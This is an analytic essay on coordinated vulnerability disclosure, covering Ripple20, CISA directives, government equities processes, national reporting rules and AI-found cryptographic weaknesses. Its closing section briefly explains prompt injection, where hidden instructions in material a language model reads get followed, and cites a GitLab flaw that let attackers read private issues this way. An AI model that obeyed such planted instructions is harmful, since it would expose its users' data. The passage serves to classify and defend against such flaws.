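The kernel security team does not give distributors advance notice. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, wrote on 1 May that if the team told anyone early, it would have to tell everyone about everything. He said that giving no advance notice was the only policy the legal and government bodies involved had accepted. His message was quoted in a Hacker News discussion with xeeeeeeeeeeenu. Notifying distributors is therefore left to the reporter, who may not know that the distributors' list exists.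 Another participant in the discussion said that the team was reasonable about requests to involve the list and had agreed to one in March.

One part of the Dirty Frag plan worked. The participants had agreed what to do if details leaked, so Kim could publish within hours, and users at least learned how to protect themselves until patches arrived.

### How many people to tell

Intel argues for a small group because every extra person might leak the secret and most of them cannot help write a fix. The illustrative calculation in the previous section supports the point about leaks. The usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement. CERT/CC suggests that vendors consider one, but notes that it is often impossible to get every party to sign. Intel's customers accepted such terms, but the news still came out six days early.

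The argument for including many vendors in an embargo is that customers of any vendor left out have no fix when attackers learn of the flaw, which is unfair to them. Attackers were using Copy Fail within two days, so these customers may have little time to protect themselves. When many users depend on vendors that nobody can identify, CERT/CC recommends a shorter embargo so that those vendors at least learn of the flaw sooner.

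Some open-source developers would rather give up most of the secrecy. tedu (2016) argued for shorter embargoes or none, partly because a collection of secret bugs is worth stealing. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, was tempted to stop using embargoes for any flaw found with AI, assuming that others could easily find it too. Abandoning embargoes would treat all vendors equally, but it would have been a poor choice for Meltdown and Spectre, whose defences took several companies months to develop.

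The number of people told about a vulnerability before publication matters less than the work each of them has to do. Processor makers needed months to develop defences for Meltdown. A Linux distributor that receives a finished patch may need only a few days to test and package it, and a national CERT needs about as long to write its advice. A coordinator can therefore notify people in waves, starting with those who have the most work to do. This keeps the group small for most of the embargo while still including everyone before publication.

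Parties told last have less time to test and no say in the disclosure date. A vendor that decides how much notice each party needs will tend to think first of its own large customers. A coordinator has less reason to favour them, although it too is more likely to remember companies it already knows. The kernel team avoids favouritism by giving nobody advance notice, but as a result, users of all the major distributions were waiting for a fix when the Copy Fail attack became public.

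## Flaws that reach critical infrastructure

A Linux distributor may need only a few days to package a finished patch, but a power station or hospital may not be able to install one for months. Restarting a controller can mean stopping the turbine or pump it runs, so engineers often save updates for a planned shutdown. Changes to medical or railway equipment may also need new safety tests or a regulator's approval. Much of this equipment is used for decades, sometimes after its manufacturer has gone out of business.

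Owners also often do not know what software their equipment contains. This was the main difficulty with Ripple20, a set of flaws that researchers published in June 2020.

### Nineteen flaws in one library

Ripple20 consists of 19 vulnerabilities in a software library from Treck, a small US company. The library handles TCP/IP, the basic protocols that devices use to communicate over a network. Over two decades, manufacturers had built it into printers, infusion pumps, industrial controllers and many other devices. JSOF, the security company that found most of the flaws, estimated in *19 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Amplified by the Supply Chain* that they affected hundreds of millions of devices or more. It called the estimate preliminary and thought the true number might be in the billions.

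Four of the flaws had CVSS severity scores of 9 or more out of 10. The worst could let an attacker take complete control of a device over the network. JSOF demonstrated one attack by switching off an outlet on an uninterruptible power supply, a battery unit that keeps other equipment running during a power cut.

Treck had already fixed four of the 19 flaws in routine updates. It fixed one of these, which had a severity score of 10, in June 2009, but devices with older versions of the library were still vulnerable eleven years later.

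### Tracing the customers

JSOF began studying Treck's library in September 2019 and found several flaws within a few months. It had trouble finding a contact at Treck, which said little at first while it consulted its lawyers. JSOF then asked some of Treck's customers, including HP and Intel, to put the two companies in touch, after which Treck cooperated.

Treck could not give JSOF a list of its customers, partly because of confidentiality agreements, so it notified them itself while JSOF, CERT/CC and CISA looked for other affected companies. Even a full list would have missed affected companies, because some customers resold the library inside their own products, often under another name. According to CERT/CC, HP issued one bulletin for flaws it had inherited through Intel and another for HP and Samsung products that contained Treck's library.

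JSOF also worked out how to recognise the library from a device's network traffic. Two security companies, CyberMDX and Forescout, used this method to identify more affected devices on their clients' networks. JSOF found it effective and thought it could be used earlier in future cases.

The company behind a separate product line in Japan was harder to reach. Treck had worked with a Japanese company, Elmic Systems, in the 1990s. After they separated, Treck kept selling the library in the United States, while Elmic, now called Zuken Elmic, sold its own version in Asia as Kasago. Zuken Elmic stopped replying to JSOF after a short exchange, even though JSOF wrote in Japanese. CERT/CC then brought in JPCERT/CC, which took over contacting Zuken Elmic and other affected companies in the region. Zuken Elmic eventually confirmed that Kasago had some of the flaws. JSOF might never have reached Kasago's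 customers without a coordinator that Japanese companies already knew.

### Two extensions were not enough

JSOF and Treck agreed on a 90-day deadline. Treck had a patch ready around the end of March 2020, about halfway through, but device makers then had to build it into their own products. Some asked for more time, in part because of Covid-19. JSOF postponed publication twice and published on 16 June, after more than 120 days. It complained that some of the companies seemed more concerned about their brands than about patching.

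Many vendors had not finished checking their products. Toshiba told CERT/CC on 19 August that it was still investigating some of its products, and Mitsubishi Electric gave a similar answer on 25 September. In late October, JSOF's list still had dozens of affected or possibly affected companies, including Honeywell and Panasonic. CISA had contacted every company on the list, including IDEC, which makes industrial controls. CISA's *Treck TCP/IP Stack (Update I)* did not include IDEC's advisory until September 2024, more than four years after publication.

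A few more weeks of secrecy would not have closed a gap of that length, and would have kept the news from operators who could already patch or disconnect their devices. SANS, a security training organisation, warned that end users probably did not know their equipment used the library, and that finding and patching it all would take years. Some devices were almost impossible to patch, for instance because the library was in a separate component whose manufacturer had gone out of business.

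### Protection without a patch

National coordinators can help these operators by publishing precautions that do not depend on the vendor. For Ripple20, CISA advised operators to keep control systems off the internet, put them behind firewalls and use secure connections for remote access.

CERT/CC gave more specific advice about network traffic. One of the flaws with a score of 10 affected devices that accepted tunnelling, in which one packet of data travels inside another. Network operators who did not need tunnelling could block tunnelled packets before they reached a vulnerable device. CERT/CC also published a rule that intrusion detection software could use to spot suspicious ones.

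Blocking traffic was less useful against the flaw JSOF considered most dangerous, despite its score of only 9. It was in how the library looked up domain names. An attacker, possibly outside the organisation's network, could exploit it by answering a request the device itself had sent. The malicious answer looked almost normal, so JSOF expected firewalls to have difficulty recognising it. CERT/CC suggested sending lookups through a secure server that would clean up the answers.

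A badly chosen filter can also interrupt legitimate traffic, and CISA tells operators to analyse the possible effects before they add defences. Laboratory testing is valuable because few operators can safely experiment on a working plant. Bean says that when there is no patch, the Idaho National Laboratory team first asks the vendor for precautions to publish, but will use recommendations from the researcher or the laboratory's testers if the vendor offers none.

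Some flaws have no patch, so operators can only take precautions. Trout Software's *ICS Security Advisories* describes a 2026 case involving Schneider Electric's SCADAPack x70, a controller for equipment at remote sites. An older locking feature protected passwords with keys built into every device, so anyone who intercepted an unlock command or a password change could recover the password. The flaw affected all versions and had no firmware fix, so operators had to change the settings.

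### CISA's industrial advisories

CISA collects this kind of advice in its industrial control system advisories, which are short summaries, mainly of the fixes and precautions that vendors have published. The Treck advisory lists the sectors at risk, including energy, healthcare and transport, and refers readers to 17 vendors' own advisories. Caterpillar had sent CERT/CC no statement, but CISA's industrial team confirmed with the company that it was affected.

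Industry groups pass the advisories on. For example, WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2025) lists new advisories for water utilities and, for some products, notes which sectors use them.

An operator still has to match each advisory to its own equipment, which can be hard. CERT/CC noted that the medical device maker B. Braun had called the Treck flaws "Skyline/2020" on its website, so a hospital searching for "Ripple20" might have missed the notice. Advisories can also go out of date. Since January 2023, CISA has not updated its advisories on Siemens products after first issuing them, according to a notice reposted alongside CISA's *Rockwell Automation Verve Asset Manager*, so operators have to follow Siemens' own advisories for later changes.

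### Known exploited vulnerabilities and BOD 26-04

Operators with more flaws than they can fix need to know which are urgent. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA created it in 2021 alongside a directive, BOD 22-01, that gave federal agencies deadlines for fixing the listed flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

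On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced that directive, along with an older one on internet-facing systems, with BOD 26-04. Its reasons included the possibility that attackers using AI will leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline for each fix depends on four questions:

1. Is the vulnerable system exposed to the public?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
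3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for each CVE identifier, and the agency answers the first for each of its own systems. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* gives examples of the resulting deadlines:

| Deadline | Example |
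|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for signs of a break-in | A flaw in the catalogue that gives total control |
| 3 days | A flaw in a publicly exposed system that attackers can automate and that gives total control, even if it is not in the catalogue |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue |
| 60 days | A flaw that gives partial control of a less exposed system |
| Next major upgrade | The lowest-risk combinations |

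These deadlines do not depend on CVSS scores, so two systems with the same flaw can have different deadlines. In *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, Carpenter (2026) considered dropping the scores the most important change in the directive. An agency can also change a deadline by taking a system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. This suits equipment that is hard to patch, because disconnecting it is often the quickest way to protect it.

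The method works less well when nobody knows what software a device contains. CISA's answers are tied to CVE identifiers, so they do not help an agency that does not know its building controls contain Treck's library. The catalogue also depends on somebody noticing an attack, which may be less likely on a pump controller than on an office server. Carpenter added that few commercial scanning tools supported this way of ranking flaws, and that large organisations would struggle to meet the three-day deadline.

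BOD 26-04 binds only civilian agencies of the federal executive branch. It excludes national security systems and certain systems run by the Department of War or the intelligence agencies. Contractors must follow it only if their contracts require it. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, required cloud providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. Agencies have until the same date to comply fully, a period of 180 days according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*.

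The KEV catalogue and the industrial advisories are not binding by themselves, so a private power company, a city water utility or a hospital can ignore them unless a law, regulator or contract requires otherwise. CISA urges such operators to follow the directive, but CISA official Butera told AFCEA, a defence and technology association, "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch."

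Most of the equipment that Ripple20 put at risk is therefore outside the directive. Extending the three-day deadline to all of it would be a mistake, because a hurried update that stops a pump or a ventilator could do the same harm as an attack. Requiring operators to isolate exposed devices quickly would be easier to justify.

### Telling operators before the public

A coordinator can also warn operators about a flaw before publishing it. ICS-CERT (2016), the US industrial response team whose work CISA later took over, aimed to give affected users enough time to obtain, test and apply protections before it disclosed a flaw. CISA's current process has the same aim.

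Some of these warnings went out through restricted government systems. ICS-CERT's advisory on gpsd, open-source software that reads data from satellite navigation receivers, appeared in a restricted library on 6 November 2018. The public version, listed by CERT@VDE (2019), followed 100 days later, on 14 February 2019.

In Japan, the government-backed agency IPA receives vulnerability reports. Its guideline, *情報セキュリティ早期警戒パートナーシップガイドライン* (2022), allows JPCERT/CC to tell government bodies and infrastructure operators about a flaw before publication if it could seriously affect essential services. JPCERT/CC must first consult IPA and the vendor, and a fix or workaround must already exist. The operators must keep the information secret, make sure their contractors do too, and use it only to protect the infrastructure. An earlier version, quoted in IPA's *ガイドラインの変更点*, made an exception for cases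 where early notice would lead to a leak.

The earlier illustrative calculation also applies to operators. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the flaw, the flaw would stay secret about 90% of the time with 100 operators, but only about 37% with 1,000. These groups also tend to grow. ICS-CERT's chief of operations, Monica Maher, told Chemical Facility Security News (2014) that her team had opened its secure portal to "a variety of ICS stakeholders" about a year earlier. The same site criticised ICS-CERT for publicly describing its restricted files on Havex, a set of hacking tools, because the descriptions could show the attackers how much investigators knew.

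The value of early notice depends on what operators can do with the time. Two weeks' notice helps little if the only remedy is an update that has to wait for next year's shutdown. It helps much more if they can block one type of traffic or disconnect a device within a day. Operators that do not know whether they have the affected component also need a way to find it, such as looking for the traffic patterns JSOF identified.

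Some operators got early protection from Ripple20 as clients of CyberMDX or Forescout. A national coordinator could instead choose which operators to protect early based on how many people depend on them. The flaws stayed secret until the planned disclosure date, even though two security companies and many vendors knew about them. This is mildly encouraging, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such groups leak.

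Early warning is therefore easiest to justify when a fix exists, publication is days or weeks away, and operators can do something useful immediately. The coordinator can tell them which protections to apply without giving them a working attack. A leak at that stage would still hurt operators who had not been warned, such as small utilities and those abroad, but vendors would have a fix to offer them. The 100 days for gpsd look too long by this standard, especially since anyone could study changes to its public code in the meantime.

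## When governments learn of unfixed flaws first

A government that learns of a flaw before the public can use the time to warn hospitals and power companies, or it can use the flaw to break into other people's computers. Many governments want to do both, but they have to choose, because a flaw is useful for spying only until the targets fix it.

EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that NSA developed, is a well-known example of what can go wrong when a government keeps a flaw secret. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that NSA had used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone might have stolen the method. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the method in April, and in May a self-spreading program called WannaCry used it to lock computers around the world, including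 many in English hospitals. The fix was two months old by then, so slow installation was also to blame. But if Microsoft had heard about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would probably still have been vulnerable.

### The US equities process

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, a case goes through these steps:

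1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, submits it to a secretariat that NSA runs. The agency recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they cannot agree, a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
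4. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the decision is to restrict, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

The agencies consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether deployers would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, but it also allows agreements with foreign governments or private companies to prevent disclosure.

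NSA has a large role in cases about cryptography. If another agency finds a flaw in a cryptographic function that NSA has approved, it must report the flaw to NSA, which then submits it to the process. This makes technical sense because few other agencies could assess such a flaw, but it also means that the agency with the most to gain from keeping the flaw secret gets to examine it first.

Outsiders have little information to judge the results by. In its first public figures, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. The office did not say how many flaws the government withheld.

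### Why reports to CISA are exempt

The VEP does not cover flaws that researchers report to CISA for coordination. CISA takes part in the process but says section 5.4 of the VEP charter exempts these reports. Without the exemption, a researcher who asked CISA for help with a vendor that had not responded might be giving intelligence agencies a new way to break into that vendor's products.

The exemption keeps the agencies from deciding whether to disclose a report, but a researcher has no practical way to check who else in the government has read it. CISA has worded the exemption to cover vulnerabilities "reported to CISA" and, elsewhere, reports "collected by CISA", which could also include flaws that its own analysts find. Neither wording covers a report sent to NSA.

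Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the same organisation both helps vendors and breaks into foreign systems. GCHQ published its own equities process in 2018 and said its default is to disclose flaws. As in the United States, the public has to trust the agency's account of how it applies the rule.

### China's two-day rule

China's *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since 1 September 2021, require vendors to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The report must name the product and its affected versions and describe the flaw's technical characteristics and likely effects. Vendors must report even if no fix exists and no one has exploited the flaw.

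The ministry shares these reports with the police ministry's cybersecurity centre and with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. The rules also encourage researchers to report flaws to several government databases, including one belonging to a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argued in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that this arrangement gives Chinese intelligence early access to flaws it can use. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to an increase in attacks from China using previously unknown flaws. Neither could see inside the Chinese agencies, so they inferred this from how the system works and from the timing of the attacks.

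Under the rules, researchers also generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor. Read literally, the rules would prevent a researcher in China who found a flaw like MadeYouReset from asking CERT/CC to coordinate disclosure, although the researcher could still write to each affected vendor separately.

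If a foreign coordinator tells a vendor in China about a flaw under embargo, the vendor may have to report it to the ministry within two days. The coordinator can tell the vendor late, which leaves the vendor's customers less protected, or accept that the Chinese government will learn of the flaw months before publication.

### Log4Shell and Alibaba

The first major test of the Chinese rules was Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to record events. If a program recorded text containing a certain kind of instruction, Log4j could fetch code from an attacker's server and run it. An attacker might only need to type that text into a login box or a chat message.

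On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team privately reported the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software. Details and working attacks became public on 9 December, and Apache released a fixed version by the next day. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its threat-sharing platform because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

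Alibaba had followed ordinary disclosure practice by telling the people who could fix the flaw. The two-day rule may not have applied, because Apache made Log4j and the rules only encourage finders to report to the government. But Alibaba used Log4j in its own services, so the ministry could argue that it was also a vendor of an affected product.

If Alibaba had reported to the ministry within two days, the ministry would have known about the flaw 13 days before the public. It could have used the time to protect Chinese companies, or passed the flaw to people who wanted to exploit it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that reviewed the episode in 2022, worried about the second possibility. The suspension probably taught Chinese companies to report to the government early even when the law does not clearly require it.

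### The European Union's narrower duty

The EU covers coordination and compulsory reporting in separate laws. Article 12 of the NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on the security of essential services, requires each member state to name one of its CSIRTs as coordinator. Either the reporter or the vendor can ask this team to act as an intermediary. Its duties include finding the affected companies, helping reporters, negotiating publication dates and managing flaws that affect several vendors. People must be able to report anonymously, and national teams are to cooperate when a flaw could seriously affect more than one country.

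NIS2 does not make vendors report their flaws to the coordinator. That duty comes from Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which has applied since 11 September 2026. It covers only actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them on a system without the owner's permission. The vendor must report to the coordinating CSIRT and to ENISA at the same time, through a single platform that ENISA runs:

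- Within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, it sends an early warning, which says where in the EU it sells the product if it knows.
- Within 72 hours, it describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, along with any precautions available.
- Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report with more detail about the flaw and its severity.

Vendors must also inform affected users. A vendor that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

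The European rule interferes with embargoes much less than the Chinese one. CERT/CC already advises participants to end an embargo if attacks have occurred, so the EU duty usually begins when the case for secrecy is already weak. The Chinese duty begins as soon as a vendor learns of a flaw, when secrecy is most valuable.

### Japan's voluntary partnership

Japan has run its Information Security Early Warning Partnership since 2004. People who find flaws can report them to IPA, which passes the reports to JPCERT/CC. JPCERT/CC contacts the vendors and agrees a publication date with them, normally aiming for about 45 days after its first attempt at contact. The two organisations then publish the flaw on a shared website, Japan Vulnerability Notes.

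The partnership is based on a government notice and guidelines, and does not penalise vendors that fail to take part. If JPCERT/CC cannot reach a developer, it can publish the developer's name and ask for help finding them. As a last resort, a committee can consider publishing the flaw without the developer's agreement. JPCERT/CC's success with Zuken Elmic in the Ripple20 case suggests that local contacts can sometimes be as effective as a legal threat, at least with a company that has a reputation to protect.

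The three systems compare as follows:

| | China | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What vendors must report | All vulnerabilities in their products | Actively exploited vulnerabilities | Nothing |
| Who receives reports | Industry ministry | National CSIRT and ENISA | IPA, then JPCERT/CC |
| Deadline | 2 days | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | None for vendors |
| Main safeguards | Limits on publication and on sharing abroad | Narrow scope, little early detail, delayed sharing | Confidentiality rules and an independent coordinator |

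China's safeguards keep flaws secret from the public and foreigners but do not stop government agencies from sharing or using them. Japan's safeguards protect best against government misuse, but its partnership also gives the authorities the least information about flaws that vendors would prefer to hide.

### A database worth stealing

While the EU was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security researchers and companies objected in an October 2023 open letter to its 24-hour reporting deadline. They warned that many government agencies would gain access to a constantly updated collection of unfixed flaws, which intelligence services could misuse and criminals could steal. They wanted vendors to report flaws only after a fix was available, and asked for a ban on using the reports for spying or attacks.

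Such thefts have happened. Mozilla disclosed in 2015 that an attacker had broken into a privileged user's account in its bug tracker, read 185 private entries (53 of them about severe flaws), and used at least one flaw to attack Firefox users. A government collection covering many vendors would be even more valuable to attackers. The same concern applies to CERT/CC's VINCE platform and to Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws.

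The final EU law has several safeguards. The early warning does not have to explain how the flaw works, and good-faith research does not count as exploitation. The CSIRT that first receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the vendor sells the product, but can delay this for security reasons, for example if the flaw is part of a coordinated disclosure. In especially sensitive cases, ENISA initially receives only general information. ENISA must also protect the platform and report any security incident that affects it.

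These safeguards address the risk of theft better than the risk of spying. The law does not include the ban that the researchers requested, and some European response teams, such as Spain's CCN-CERT, belong to intelligence services. For a product sold throughout the EU, a full report can reach 27 national teams and ENISA. Under the earlier illustrative calculation, if each had a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, it would stay secret about 75% of the time, compared with about 97% if each had a 0.1% chance. But attackers already know about every flaw in the collection, so a leak would mainly help other attackers copy their methods. A leak from a Chinese collection of flaws not yet used in attacks could do more damage.

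### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, the US government received reports of flaws that no vendor could fix alone. They were in public-key cryptography, which lets two computers set up a private connection without having communicated before, and lets people check who signed a message or software update. Most older systems use either RSA or elliptic curves, which depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but a large quantum computer could. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published "post-quantum" standards that depend on different mathematics.

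*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

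The public learned of the findings on 2 December, when the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The White House's cyber office (ONCD), NSA and CISA saw no "immediate and widespread threat". NSA was more urgent in a separate warning to operators of classified and military networks, telling them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It also published guidance on which older methods to find and remove. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly supported a faster move, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

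Britain's NCSC issued a notice the same day urging organisations to follow its own timetable for the change. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. He referred to NSA any questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

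On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

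The announcements were easy to confuse with theoretical work that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That work was on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, while the secret findings concerned the old standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure process "messy and confusing" and described how the lack of detail had encouraged increasingly alarming speculation online. NIST sets the civilian standards and could have helped, but its one statement, posted late on 3 December, named no algorithms and did not seem to address the secret findings, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

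### The reported request for a pause

Several news organisations reported that NSA had asked the companies to pause their research on breaking cryptography. In Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. One said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei also reported the request but thought it unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI's statement announced limits on access to the findings and on what their models would help users do, but no pause. NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). It is therefore fairly likely that some work stopped, but uncertain how much and on what terms.

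Reuters's sources said the NSA was also considering longer-term rules. Researchers might need US security clearances for sensitive work, and the NSA might require a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One source said that the delay at Anthropic was nearly two months and that some estimates place Chinese AI models only about 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause would use up most of defenders' lead. Requiring clearances could also exclude many of the companies'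 own cryptographers, some of whom might lose access to their own work.

Giving NSA a first look would resemble China's reporting rule in one important way, because an agency that benefits from unfixed flaws would learn of them before most of the people who need protection. NSA's public warning is some evidence that it put defence first in this case. But an agency could quickly move its own government's networks to new encryption and still read the traffic of networks that switch later. Nobody outside the government can say whether NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which Soghoian considers a central question.

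It also seems unknown whether the findings went through the equities process. CISA's exemption applies to reports made through its own coordination programme, but the companies reportedly went to NSA and the AI standards centre. The government announced publicly that a problem existed, but the announcement did not include the description of the flaw that vendors normally receive after a decision to disclose.

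### Who tells the vendors about a broken algorithm

It is harder to coordinate a fix for a weak algorithm than for a mistake that many programmers have made separately. In the MadeYouReset case, each vendor could correct its own code, but if the mathematics is weak, even a perfectly written program is flawed. Vendors can only replace the algorithm, and both ends of a connection must support the replacement before either can use it. The flaw could affect almost every maker of software or equipment that communicates securely.

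No organisation clearly has the job of telling all the affected vendors. NIST can withdraw an algorithm from its standards but does not distribute the products that use it. NSA understands the flaw and can direct operators of national security systems, but many cryptographers distrust it. CERT/CC and CISA have the contacts and the experience, and at least CISA joined the public statement. Soghoian argues that NIST should speak for the government and that independent cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to discuss them. This would probably produce better advice, although NIST would still need a coordinator to reach vendors.

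A few large companies learned more than the rest. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that his company had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, had to work from NSA's published guidance. He concluded from the methods it flagged that the weakness was probably in the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, and that RSA and a larger curve might be safe enough for the time being. If Valsorda is right, many companies could make a quick temporary change, but that change might be a waste of time if Prince's broader advice is right.

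The announcement resembled the limited warning in FIRST's use case 3, but OpenSSL's users waited only five days for the details. Here, nobody has promised a date for the details, and although the replacement already exists, installing it everywhere will take years.

There are good reasons to withhold a working method for that long, but the argument for also withholding the algorithm's name is weaker. The name would show rival researchers where to look, which matters if they have the resources for only one large search. However, only a few algorithms protect most internet traffic, and Valsorda narrowed them down within days. The name would help deployers a lot, because they could replace the weakest systems first. Soghoian warns that without it they may rush to replace everything, which would cost more and cause more outages. Delay also does harm here that it usually does not do with software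 flaws. NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and a future update cannot protect messages that have already been copied.

The best compromise would probably be to brief the maintainers of major cryptographic libraries along with the large companies, then name the algorithms publicly once those libraries and services have a replacement ready. A CVE identifier could then help deployers track the problem. The method could stay secret for longer.

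### HAWK, a flaw nobody had to keep secret

Disclosure is much simpler before people start using an algorithm. HAWK was a proposed digital signature method and a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, although experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years. At half strength, a key that should take about 2^128 steps to break takes about 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

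Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal the next day. No product depended on HAWK, so no deployers needed protection and no vendors needed time to write a fix. Other cryptographers could check the attack immediately and look for similar weaknesses in their own designs.

The risk of publishing a weakness depends on how close it comes to a practical attack, as well as on how widely the algorithm is used. Anthropic also published its lattice research, although post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, according to Whitehouse. Outside cryptographers judged that work interesting but no threat to systems in use, so publication gave attackers little. The secret findings concern older algorithms in wide use, and neither the companies nor the government has said how close they come to a practical attack. If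 the reported pause covers all AI research on breaking cryptography, it may also delay work on candidates like HAWK, whose weaknesses researchers can still publish without putting anyone at risk.

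## Why flaws in machine-learning systems are harder to coordinate

A weak encryption algorithm makes software insecure even if programmers implement it correctly. Machine-learning models can have a similar problem because developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model handles a large set of examples well. An attacker may later find inputs that make the model misbehave.

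### Faulty code or learned behaviour

A coordinator can sort most reports about AI by whether correcting a particular program would remove the flaw. If it would, the existing process works much as it does for other software. If the flaw lies in what the model has learned, the process often fails.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of two kinds of flaw. The first is a familiar kind, a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a toolkit for building models. In a buffer overflow, a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The flaw received a CVE identifier like any other. In the second example, researchers printed a pattern on a T-shirt that stopped two popular image-recognition models from noticing the person wearing it, even though the software around the models was working correctly.

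Prompt injection falls between the two. An attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* explains that a model often has no way to tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. Application builders can still fix particular cases. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to read private issues (discussion threads). That flaw has a CVE identifier and a list of corrected versions, but the general weakness in language models remains. How a flaw is sorted therefore depends on who can correct it, which the type of attack does not determine.

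*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) classifies published CVE records similarly, as attacks on AI models, flaws in the AI supply chain, or flaws unrelated to AI.

### A thought experiment with CVE identifiers

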